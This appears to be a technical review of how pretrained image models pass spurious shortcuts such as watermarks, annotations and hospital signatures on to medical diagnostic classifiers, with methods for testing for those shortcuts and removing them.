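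Some of that information is medically legitimate. An enlarged heart, for example, is visible without the lungs, and fluid around the lungs can extend beyond the area the team removed. But a radiology resident who looked at films without lungs found only 2 of the 35 conditions present, one of them an enlarged heart. The networks apparently used something a trained reader doesn't, though the resident saw far fewer films.

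On X-rays from the NIH, networks trained on images with the lungs removed had AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.63, as one would expect if they had learned cues specific to PadChest. But networks trained only on the exact outline of the lungs did no better (0.53 to 0.60), so shortcuts can't be the only reason for the poor results. The study shows that the target dataset contains shortcuts, but because it didn't include a network trained from scratch for comparison, it doesn't show whether ImageNet pretraining made the network more likely to learn them.

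The same study included eye photographs, in which doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Relevance maps highlighted the disc, but these maps show only where a network finds its evidence, not which property of that region it uses. The network's answers also changed with how much of the image around the disc was visible, so it may have been using the disc's size, which is not a sign of glaucoma by itself.

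### How a representation passes on a flaw

Kauffmann and colleagues looked for flaws in the shared base itself, before anyone had built a classifier on it. Their X-ray experiment used PubMedCLIP, which turns each picture x into a list of numbers Φ(x). The similarity of two pictures is the sum of the products of their numbers:

similarity(x, x′) = Φ(x)·Φ(x′)

Suppose the list has just two numbers, one that responds to printed annotations and one that responds to cloudy lungs. Two COVID-19 films with annotations might both have the list (3, 1). Their similarity is 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. The base correctly treats the two films as alike, but 9 of the 10 comes from the annotations, which are not a sign of the disease.

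In a real network, no single number has such a clear meaning. The team used BiLRP, which traces each product back through the layers to pairs of regions, one in each picture. In pairs of COVID-19 films, the regions that contributed most to the similarity were the annotations. The method doesn't need labels for the annotations or for where the films came from, so it can reveal a flaw that nobody suspected, though a person still has to recognise the problem in the maps.

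The classifier that the team trained on PubMedCLIP shows how such a flaw is passed on. Its score for a new film can also be written in terms of similarities to the training films x₁, …, x_N:

score(x) = α₁·similarity(x, x₁) + … + α_N·similarity(x, x_N) + θ

Training sets the weights α and the constant θ. COVID-19 films get positive or zero weights, and other films get negative or zero weights. In the two-number example, an annotated film of a healthy patient, (3, 0), has a similarity of 9 with an annotated COVID-19 film, while an unannotated film of a COVID-19 patient, (0, 1), has a similarity of only 1 with it. The annotated COVID-19 film therefore counts much more towards a positive diagnosis for the healthy patient than for the patient with COVID-19.

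All of the real classifier's false alarms came from the collection that contained the COVID-19 cases. Its class-balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on sick and on healthy patients) was 88.6% on the whole test set but only 75.2% on that collection. A developer who looked only at the overall figure could easily have missed the problem.

Relevance maps of the classifier suggest a reason for the false alarms. Most of the negative training films came from the NIH, and annotations in the upper right corner counted as evidence against COVID-19. Healthy patients' films from the other collection had different annotations, so they lacked this evidence for a negative diagnosis. This explanation fits the error rates, but the study reports no test of the classifier with the annotations erased. The truck experiment included a removal test, so it provides stronger evidence that a model uses a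 spurious feature.

It is also unclear which stage of training made PubMedCLIP sensitive to annotations. Its developers took CLIP, which was trained on general web images, and trained it further on captioned radiology images. Kauffmann and colleagues report no X-ray results for the original CLIP, so the flaw could come from either stage.

The team's experiment with fish shows that a base can be reliable for one task and flawed for another. They trained classifiers to tell 16 kinds of fish apart, then tested them only on photographs that also showed people, with the classes rebalanced:

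| Pretrained network | Accuracy, all fish pictures | Accuracy, pictures with people |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised | 86.2% | 84.2% |

SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which the truck logo had barely affected, lost the most accuracy here. Both learned by matching different crops of the same picture, and Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that a person in the centre makes the crops easy to match without using features of the fish. Pictures with people may also be harder to classify for other reasons, but all four classifiers were tested on the same pictures. A hospital therefore can't assume that a base that passed a test for one shortcut is safe for a new task.

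### Pathology models that recognise the hospital

The broadest evidence about shared bases pretrained on medical images comes from pathology, where doctors diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue. Hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, which leaves recognisable differences between their images. Pathology foundation models learn from large collections of tissue images, so this evidence is about medical pretraining rather than ImageNet. Medical pretraining can reduce some shortcuts, as RadImageNet did, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore which hospital an image came from.

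To measure this, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, ran 2,000 small tissue images through ten foundation models. For each image, they found the 50 others with the most similar representations and computed a robustness index over the whole dataset:

index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same hospital

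If an average of 30 of the 50 neighbours share the cancer type and 40 share the hospital, the index is 30 / 40 = 0.75. An index above 1 means the representation follows biology more than the hospital. The comparison is reasonably fair here because the dataset has five cancer types and five hospitals. With only two hospitals, about half of the neighbours would share the hospital by chance.

Of the ten models, only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a simple classifier trained on its output identified the hospital correctly 99.3% of the time, but the cancer type only 83.0% of the time.

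*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 20 models. Its benchmark, PathoROB, covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. The Berlin research institute BIFOLD developed the benchmark with the company Aignostics and other partners, and reports that a classifier could identify the source hospital from the models' features with 88% to 98% accuracy.

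PathoROB also has a robustness index, which *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes as the degree to which biological features outweigh hospital signatures among neighbouring images. It uses a different scale from the earlier index, so their values aren't comparable. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer models, the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 and none was fully robust, though models with more training data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.692).

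Further training can raise these scores. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), it raised the index of every model tested, by between 0.048 and 0.366. Scores also differ between models, so a developer's choice of base matters.

### Information a model contains and information it uses

As with neuron 427 and head L8H10, finding information in a model doesn't show that a diagnosis depends on it. Zech and colleagues trained a network that correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai films, but this shows only that the films contain the information. The evidence that their pneumonia networks used it comes from the experiment in which they changed the pneumonia rates.

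De Jong's team also tested whether hospital information contributes to errors. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the most common label among the images most similar to it. When the classifier was wrong, they checked which hospitals the neighbours with the wrongly predicted cancer type came from. If the hospital had no influence, about one in five of these neighbours would have come from the same hospital as the image. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

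For this kind of classifier, hospital information clearly leads to errors. But a nearest-neighbour classifier can't learn to ignore part of the representation, whereas a trained last layer can. Suppose the representation has one number for cancer and one for the hospital:

score = w₁·cancer + w₂·hospital

If cancer is equally common at every hospital in the target dataset, the second number doesn't help predict it, and training tends to give that number little weight. If most of the cancer images come from one hospital, a large w₂ improves the training score. The target dataset therefore largely determines whether the classifier uses the shortcut that the base makes available.

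BIFOLD describes a case from PathoROB in which a classifier confidently labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal because the image came from a hospital that the classifier had associated with healthy tissue. This error happened in an experiment, but the same kind of error in a patient's diagnosis could delay cancer treatment.

The hospital signature is also visible in the images, for instance in the colour of the stain, so a classifier trained from scratch could learn the same shortcut. Neither pathology study shows how much of the problem comes from pretraining. A different risk is that a model inherits a response to a pattern that never appears in the target dataset, like the yellow circles in the tennis-ball experiment. Balancing the hospitals would not remove that response.

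### Why a shared base could make errors more serious

A second opinion is useful only if the second reader makes different mistakes. Suppose two products each miss 100 of 1,000 cancers. If their errors are independent, they miss about 10 of the same cancers. Now suppose a flaw in a shared base makes both products miss the same 50 cancers, and their other errors are independent. They then miss about 53 of the same cancers, even though each still misses 100 in total.

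None of these medical studies measured how often products with the same base fail on the same patients. The risk should be greatest when developers freeze the base, because every classifier then receives identical features. Full fine-tuning can make networks diverge. Networks with different bases can also share errors if they are trained on the same target data, as may have happened with the fine-tuned ImageNet and RadImageNet networks. A good test would be to train pairs of classifiers on the same target data, some with a shared base and some with different bases, and compare how often both classifiers in a pair fail on the same patients.

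A correction to a shared base can also spread to the models built on it. Kauffmann and colleagues argue for fixing the base, because otherwise each developer has to find and correct the same flaw in every new classifier. But they note that a base with a known flaw may remain in use for a long time, since new versions take time and retraining is expensive. BIFOLD says the PathoROB benchmark has begun to influence new models, including one from Aignostics, which uses the benchmark to demonstrate the model's robustness. Aignostics helped develop the benchmark, so independent tests of the model's robustness would be valuable.

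Many studies of adapted medical models would probably miss a shared flaw. In their review of 705 studies, Phuntsho and colleagues could confirm that 173 (24.5%) had tested their model on independent data from elsewhere. Only 10 reported how well the model's probabilities matched the actual rate of disease or how uncertain its predictions were. Comparing probabilities with disease rates on the unstamped images in the earlier example would expose the problem, because the classifier gives the cloudy ones too low a probability.

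### Evidence of harm to patients

None of the studies discussed here traces a patient's misdiagnosis to a feature that a model inherited from general pretraining. The COVID-19 classifiers may have had little opportunity to cause such harm. Imaging Technology News reports that several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, one of the flawed models, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. He was assessing those early models, so his view may not apply to later products.

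To trace a wrong diagnosis to pretraining, investigators would need the original image, evidence that removing the spurious pattern corrects the prediction, and a comparison model whose pretraining did not include the pattern. They would also need records showing that the wrong prediction affected the patient's care. Hospitals may not keep all of this information, so the lack of a documented case is weak evidence that no such error has occurred.

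Müller and Berens list the EU AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of AI-enabled medical devices among the frameworks that stress robustness, fairness and transparency. Those aims are too general to determine whether a manufacturer must examine a pretrained component separately from the finished device. Testing the finished device can reveal an inherited shortcut only if the test images contain the relevant pattern, and a manufacturer that downloads its pretrained base may not know which patterns to include.

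## How can a developer test for an inherited feature and remove it?

As a basic test, a developer can add a suspected pattern to target images and count how many predictions change. The developer also needs to compare the results with those of a model that could not have inherited the feature, because almost any mark on an image causes some errors. The test covers only the patterns the developer thinks to try, and most removal methods also need an example of the pattern.

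### A test in four steps

The developer first lists candidate patterns. For an ImageNet network, the list should include Chinese characters, web addresses and timestamps. The hospitals that will use the model may add others, such as tags and stamps. Using DORA to search for unusual units can suggest more. The list should also include a neutral mark, such as random strokes of the same size and contrast as the text, to show how the model responds to any unfamiliar object.

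The next step is to add each pattern to target images that the model has not trained on. Bykov and colleagues wrote their seven random characters in font size 30 on pictures of 224 × 224 pixels and kept the whole string visible. On chest X-rays, the text should also stay off the lungs, because hiding a lesion can change the diagnosis even if the model ignores the text. The images should include both sick and healthy patients, because a watermark that raises the pneumonia score causes errors only among the healthy ones.

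The developer then repeats the test on a model trained from scratch on the same target dataset. Suppose both models correctly classify the same 900 X-rays, each from a different patient. Chinese characters flip 90 of the pretrained model's predictions (10%) and 27 of the other model's (3%). If the 3% reflects the effect of covering part of the film, pretraining accounts for the remaining 7 percentage points. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a standard error of

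√(0.10 × 0.90 / 900 + 0.03 × 0.97 / 900) = 0.0115

The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, or about 4.7 to 9.3 points. This assumes the samples are independent, but both models saw the same X-rays. If 20 X-rays flipped in both models, 70 only in the pretrained model and 7 only in the other, an interval that accounts for this pairing is slightly narrower, at about 5.1 to 8.9 points.

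The neutral mark shows how much of the excess is specific to text. If random strokes flip 40 predictions in the pretrained model and 25 in the other model, the pretrained model has 15 extra errors unrelated to writing. Subtracting those from the 63 excess errors for Chinese characters leaves 48, or 5.3 points.

These intervals account only for variation from the choice of X-rays. Training runs of the same model can also differ, so the developer should train each model several times. A model trained from scratch may be less accurate or less certain of its answers, which makes its predictions easier to flip and could hide an inherited response. If the developer tests 20 harmless patterns at the usual 5% threshold, about one will look significant by chance, so any finding should be confirmed on fresh images.

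The last step is to find the units responsible. The developer computes the sensitivity measure d for each unit, using target images with and without the pattern, and sets the most sensitive units to their average activation on plain images. If the number of flips falls from 90 to about 30, those units account for most of the response. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen units should leave the number of flips near 90.

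A high d is weak evidence without this intervention. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that an analyst can identify the site of a brain scan from a network's output even before pretraining. Some units will likewise separate images with text from plain ones even if pretraining has taught them nothing, so an untrained network is a useful control.

A negative result rules out only the patterns, sizes and positions that the developer tried. Even with no flips in 900 X-rays, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%.

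### Looking for patterns that nobody suspects

SpRAy can find more candidate features by clustering relevance maps, which is how it exposed the copyright tag on horse pictures. It first shrinks the maps to the same small size and links each one to the maps most like it. If some maps highlight the lungs and others highlight a corner of the image, the linked maps form two groups.

Spectral clustering finds these groups by computing the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the links. Each completely separate group produces one eigenvalue of zero. If a few links join two otherwise separate groups, one of their two zeros becomes slightly larger. The developer therefore counts the eigenvalues before the first large jump and inspects that many groups by eye.

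Relevance maps can't highlight the watermark if no target image has it. SpRAy can still find the watermark if the developer runs it on the original pretrained network and its source dataset. The developer can then run the overlay test on the patterns SpRAy finds.

In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues tested how well explanations work when the user doesn't know what to look for. They planted cues in training images so that they knew which models relied on the cues. They then tried relevance maps, scores for chosen concepts, and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction. These explanations were ineffective at revealing an unknown cue, especially one that is hard to see, such as a blurred background. Relevance maps could also suggest that a model used a cue when it didn't.

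A user needs some idea of the cue to interpret an explanation. A concept score requires someone to choose the concept, and a map that highlights the background doesn't show whether the model responds to the background's content or its blur. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023) add in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* that a model can have a hidden shortcut even after a user has accepted its explanations. The images that the user checked may not have triggered the shortcut.

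A simpler check can show whether the target dataset contains a shortcut. The developer trains a model only on facts about how each image was made and sees how well it predicts the disease. *Seeing Beyond the Lesion* (2026) did this for 245 slides of brain tissue from 186 patients whose biopsies had missed the lesion. Slide size alone largely reproduced the image models' performance at predicting broad categories of disease, but it didn't explain their better-than-chance performance on three finer distinctions. This baseline takes little work and needs no relevance maps, but it can't reveal an inherited response to something missing from the dataset.

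### Dropping sensitive units

Once a developer knows the pattern, the simplest remedy is to stop the new last layer from using the units that respond to it. Bykov and colleagues ranked the units before the last layer of a pretrained DenseNet-161 by their d for Chinese characters and excluded the most sensitive ones. They then trained a new last layer on Caltech-256, a collection of everyday photographs, with all other weights frozen.

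Leaving out 0.5% of the units, about 11 of 2,208, greatly reduced the new outputs' sensitivity to Chinese characters. Leaving out as many as 10% had no significant effect on accuracy. The developer needs to know what the watermark looks like but doesn't need real examples of it, because random characters on ordinary pictures are enough to rank the units.

The result shows that a small group of units supplied much of the sensitivity. However, the team measured output sensitivity with d, which doesn't show how many predictions the characters would have flipped. The experiment also used a frozen network. With full fine-tuning, the remaining units could learn to respond to text, because earlier layers still contain information about it.

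### Retraining or recalibrating the output

Last-layer retraining keeps all the units but changes their weights in the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues proposed a version called Deep Feature Reweighting in 2022. The developer trains the model normally, freezes everything except the last layer, and retrains that layer on a small set of held-out images. In this set, every combination of label and shortcut is equally common, so the shortcut no longer helps predict the label. The developer therefore has to know which of these images contain the shortcut.

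In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) tested this method on chest drains. They fine-tuned a DenseNet-121, pretrained on ImageNet, to detect pneumothorax on CheXpert X-rays. In the training set, 75% of patients with pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 25% of those without it. The model's AUC was 0.995 on test patients who had either both pneumothorax and a drain or neither, but only 0.23 on those who had one without the other.

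The harmonic mean of those two AUCs is 0.37. It gives more weight to the lower value, so a model can't score well by succeeding on only one test. Last-layer retraining raised the harmonic mean to 0.56.

Kina and Petersen's own method, recalibration, raised it to 0.73 without retraining the network. An ordinary classifier learns that pneumothorax is common among patients with drains and rare among the others, and it adjusts its probabilities accordingly. Recalibration removes that adjustment. If the disease rate in a group is p, a probability r can be converted to a common rate q with the formula

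new probability = (q/p)·r / [(q/p)·r + ((1 − q)/(1 − p))·(1 − r)]

With q set to 0.5, two patients might get these results:

| Patient | Disease rate in the group | Original probability | Recalibrated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| With drain | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Without drain | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The classifier had ranked the patient with the drain higher only because drains were associated with disease. After the correction, the other patient ranks higher. Kina and Petersen applied the same idea by fitting a separate calibration curve to each group.

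Recalibration brought the AUC to 0.73 on both tests, so the network had learned signs of pneumothorax as well as the drain. It also reduced performance on patients for whom the shortcut had worked. The test set contained only 100 X-rays. Another classifier, with an AUC of 0.84, supplied the drain labels, and the team kept only the X-rays with that classifier's most confident predictions.

The method is difficult to use in practice mainly because the developer has to know whether each new patient has a drain. If software can reliably recognise a printed watermark on every new film, erasing the watermark may be simpler.

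### Pruning what clean images never use

Linhardt and colleagues suggest a remedy, Explanation-Guided Exposure Minimization, that doesn't require the developer to identify the shortcut. A user reviews the model's explanations on a set of images and approves those that look right. The method then weakens parts of the model that the approved explanations did not cover. The team reports that this greatly reduced reliance on hidden shortcuts and improved accuracy on new data.

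A simplified version for a single unit shows the principle. Let w be the unit's weight and m the average of its squared activation on the approved images. The aim is to keep the unit's contribution on those images almost unchanged while making its weight as small as possible. If a penalty λ controls the balance between the two, the best new weight is

w(new) = w × m / (m + λ)

With λ = 0.1, a unit that responds to cloudy lungs might have m = 4 and so keep 98% of its weight. A watermark detector that barely activates on the approved images might have m = 0.001 and keep only 1%. If the detector's original weight was 0.4 and a watermark raises its activation by 5, the watermark now changes the score by 0.02 instead of 2.

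The reason fine-tuning leaves a silent detector unchanged also suggests how to remove it. But a detector for a rare disease may be equally silent if none of the clean images shows that disease, so the developer needs clean images that cover everything the model should recognise. The method also can't easily remove an unwanted response from a unit that the ordinary task uses.

### Removing a direction

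A network's response to text may be spread over many units. Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), from *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, treats such a response as a direction in the network's activations. The developer collects images with and without the artefact and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1, is the direction v.

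One version of ClArC removes this direction when the model is in use and needs no retraining. If h is the list of activations for an image and c is the average for clean images, the corrected list is

h(new) = h − [(h − c)·v]·v

For example, suppose the clean average is c = (1, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). A watermarked image's activations of (4, 5) differ from c by (3, 4), which equals 5v, so the correction returns them to (1, 1).

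Another version of ClArC uses the artefact's direction during fine-tuning. According to Müller and Berens, it augments the network's internal representations instead of editing the images. It adds the direction to the activations of every class, so the artefact no longer predicts any of them.

Later work tries to limit the side effects. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer and colleagues penalise the network during fine-tuning if its output changes along the artefact's direction. *Reactive Model Correction*, by Bareeva and colleagues, applies a correction only under certain conditions, such as when the artefact appears in the image, so that clean images keep their original activations.

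All these versions require examples of the artefact and a direction that captures most of the response, but a single direction may not be enough. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* uses iterative null-space projection, which trains a linear classifier to identify the site, removes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats the process. Each round removes more information about the site but may also remove information about the patient.

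*With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) tested a simpler correction on stomach tissue, subtracting each hospital's average from the features of its slides. This lowered the share of slides for which a nearest-neighbour classifier identified the correct hospital from 91.0% to 70.9%. Always guessing the most common hospital would be right 52% of the time. Two stronger corrections, which also removed differences in spread, lowered the figure to 58.7% and 57.0%. But one slide classifier did no better on the medical task with these stronger corrections, scoring 0.814 and 0.825, compared with 0.827 when only the averages were subtracted.

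### Training features to hide the hospital

Adversarial training is meant to remove information about the hospital from a model's features while keeping information about the disease. In *Adversarial Hospital-Invariant Feature Learning for WSI Patch Classification*, Zhang and Luber (2025) put a small trainable network, called an adapter, after a frozen pathology model. One classifier uses the adapter's output to identify the cancer type, and another uses it to identify the hospital. The hospital classifier learns normally, but the training signal it passes back to the adapter has its sign reversed, so each update should make the hospital harder to identify from the features.

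Their main dataset had 4,029 small images of breast cancer from four hospitals. For each model, they measured how well a classifier could predict the hospital and the cancer type. These are the AUCs for UNI, a widely used pathology model:

| Correction | AUC, hospital | AUC, cancer type |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.948 | 0.982 |
| Changing the colours | 0.914 | 0.920 |
| Adversarial training | 0.579 | 0.961 |
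| Aligning hospitals with CCA | 0.450 | 0.470 |

Adversarial training appears to remove most of the hospital signal while reducing accuracy only slightly. The method in the last row, which is based on canonical correlation analysis, removed the hospital signal along with all useful information about the cancer type, so a correction should not be judged only by how well it removes the hospital signal.

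The hospital AUC after adversarial training doesn't prove that the hospital information was removed, because the hospital classifier may have stopped working. With another model, MUSK, the classifier's AUC was exactly 0.500 in all five test rounds, which is what a classifier scores if it gives every image the same output. With UNI, the classifier identified the hospital 21.7% of the time, while always choosing the most common hospital would have been right about 30% of the time. The preprint doesn't describe training a new hospital classifier on the adapted features. If a new classifier could identify the hospital, the information would still be there.

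Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, a conference paper on the same approach, says that it maintains or improves disease classification, particularly at unseen hospitals. The preprint makes a similar claim, but its tables come from cross-validation in which different slides from the same hospitals appear in training and testing. Its disease AUC fell by 0.001 to 0.021 for nine of the ten models that can be compared fairly. (The team used the remaining model, CONCH, to choose the images.)

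The method also requires a hospital label for every training image. BIFOLD reports that in the PathoROB study (Kömen et al., *Nature Communications*, 2026), other corrections applied to finished pathology models reduced hospital-driven errors but did not eliminate them.

### Separating features and learning from a clean teacher

Müller and Berens compared adversarial training with methods that split a network's features into two lists, one for the disease and one for the confounder. Training minimises

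loss = classification error + λ × dependence between the lists

The methods measure dependence differently. One measure, distance correlation, is zero only if the two lists are statistically independent. A larger λ makes training more strongly favor keeping information about the confounder out of the disease list.

The benchmark included chest X-rays with fluid around the lungs, where the confounder was the patient's sex, and eye scans with deposits called drusen, where it was an artificial image filter. Disease and confounder matched in 95% of the training images, and the test reversed this link:

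| Method | AUC, X-rays | Sex identified from the disease list | AUC, eye scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing the training data | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 69% | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 |

On X-rays, rebalancing did almost as well as the best methods, even though the disease list still revealed the patient's sex 67% of the time (50% is chance). So a developer who cares mainly about predictions may not need to remove every trace of the confounder. On eye scans, though, separating the features brought a larger gain.

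All the methods in the table use a confounder label for each training image. Even the ordinary networks learned to predict both the disease and the confounder. The mutual information method also needs many extra training steps. The medical networks did not start from pretrained weights, so the benchmark measures how well these methods prevent a new shortcut rather than remove an inherited one.

Distillation requires less labelling. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) set aside 20% of a dataset, free of the shortcut and with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients. They trained a "specialist teacher" network on this subset, then trained a student on the other 80%, which contained the shortcut. Small classifiers attached to the intermediate layers of both networks predicted the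 disease. Training penalised the student for wrong diagnoses and for any difference between its probabilities and the teacher's at each of these layers.

To measure bias, the team compared the share of sick patients that the model found when the shortcut matched the link in the training data with the share it found when it didn't. In a pneumothorax test where a planted cue was strongly linked to the disease (95% prevalence), the differences were:

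| Planted cue | Ordinary training | With the teacher | Trained without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square in a fixed place | 0.912 | 0.089 | 0.020 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.939 | 0.372 | 0.131 |

The teacher removed most of the bias caused by the square cue but left a substantial difference with the noise cue. The student's images did not need cue labels, but someone had to choose a clean subset. That was easy because the team had added the cues itself. If the shortcut were unknown, a person might include images containing it in the "clean" subset by mistake.

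A specialist teacher may also fail to correct an inherited response. If the teacher and student start from the same pretrained weights, both may respond to a watermark that neither sees during training. Their outputs would agree on every training image, so distillation would not correct the student's response to the watermark.

### When removal destroys useful information

Removing a feature is safest when it has nothing in common with the signs of disease. Take the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) again, and suppose a disease changes the activations along u = (1, 0). The two directions overlap, with u·v = 0.6. After the developer removes v, a classifier that uses the first number retains only

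1 − (u·v)² = 1 − 0.36 = 64%

of the disease signal. If the directions were perpendicular, it would retain all of it, and if they were identical, none.

Sometimes the dataset makes it impossible to tell a spurious feature from a real one. If every COVID-19 film comes from one hospital and every other film from another, the labels for hospital and disease are identical. An adversarial method that removes all information about the hospital must also remove all information about the disease on those films. Kina and Petersen warn that discarding all information correlated with a shortcut can make a model worse at its main task. To separate hospital from disease, a developer needs films of patients with and without COVID-19 from each hospital.

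After any correction, the developer should repeat the overlay test and measure accuracy on clean images separately for each diagnosis, because the overall AUC can stay the same while the model stops recognising a rare disease. The overlay test should include patterns that the developer didn't use to make the correction, since a network that no longer responds to Chinese characters may still respond to Latin letters.

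### When to replace the base

The remedies differ in how well they can deal with a watermark that appears on no target image:

| Remedy | What the developer needs | Can it remove an absent watermark? |
|---|---|---|
| Drop sensitive units | Real or artificial examples | Yes, if a few units carry the response |
| Retrain the last layer | A small balanced set | Partly, if the developer adds the watermark to some images |
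| Recalibrate the output | The shortcut's presence on each new image | Only with added examples and a way to detect it in use |
| Prune unused parts | A broad set of approved images | Yes, even if nobody has identified it |
| Remove a direction | Examples with and without it | Yes, if the direction captures the response |
| Adversarial training or separate features | A label for every training image | Only if the developer adds it to training images |
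| Learn from a clean teacher | A clean subset and a teacher without the flaw | Not reliably if both networks have the same base |

The answers in the last column are inferred from how the methods work. None of the removal experiments measured whether an ImageNet watermark stopped affecting a medical model's diagnoses.

If several pretrained models are available, switching to another may be easier than repairing one. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) compared 20 frozen pathology models using CRoMa, a measure of how strongly biology outweighs other influences on their features. Models with higher scores lost less performance as the data used to train a simple classifier on their features became more confounded. The relationship was weaker on data from other sources, with correlations of 0.64, 0.85 and 0.77 on three benchmarks.

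This is more encouraging than the yellow-square experiments, where the source model's sensitivity did not predict the adapted model's. The results probably differ because these classifiers used frozen features and were trained on data containing the confounder. The score may be less useful for full fine-tuning or when the training data has no watermarks, so a developer should still run the overlay test on the adapted model.

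Cleaning the source data makes sense for an organisation that pretrains its own base and expects many teams to use it. The organisation can delete the watermarked pictures, erase the marks or add similar marks equally often to every class. A single correction then protects every later model, but the organisation must pretrain again. It must also find nearly every watermarked picture, because even a small share of marked pictures affected the adapted network in the yellow-square experiments.

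Training from scratch removes every inherited feature, including those nobody has found. It is most practical with a large target dataset. Raghu and colleagues found that ImageNet pretraining improved performance only slightly on their large collections of retinal photographs and chest X-rays. But with only 248 X-rays, the randomly initialised networks in *Source Matters* failed to learn the task. Networks trained from scratch can also still learn shortcuts from the target data, as the X-ray networks in Müller and Berens's benchmark did.
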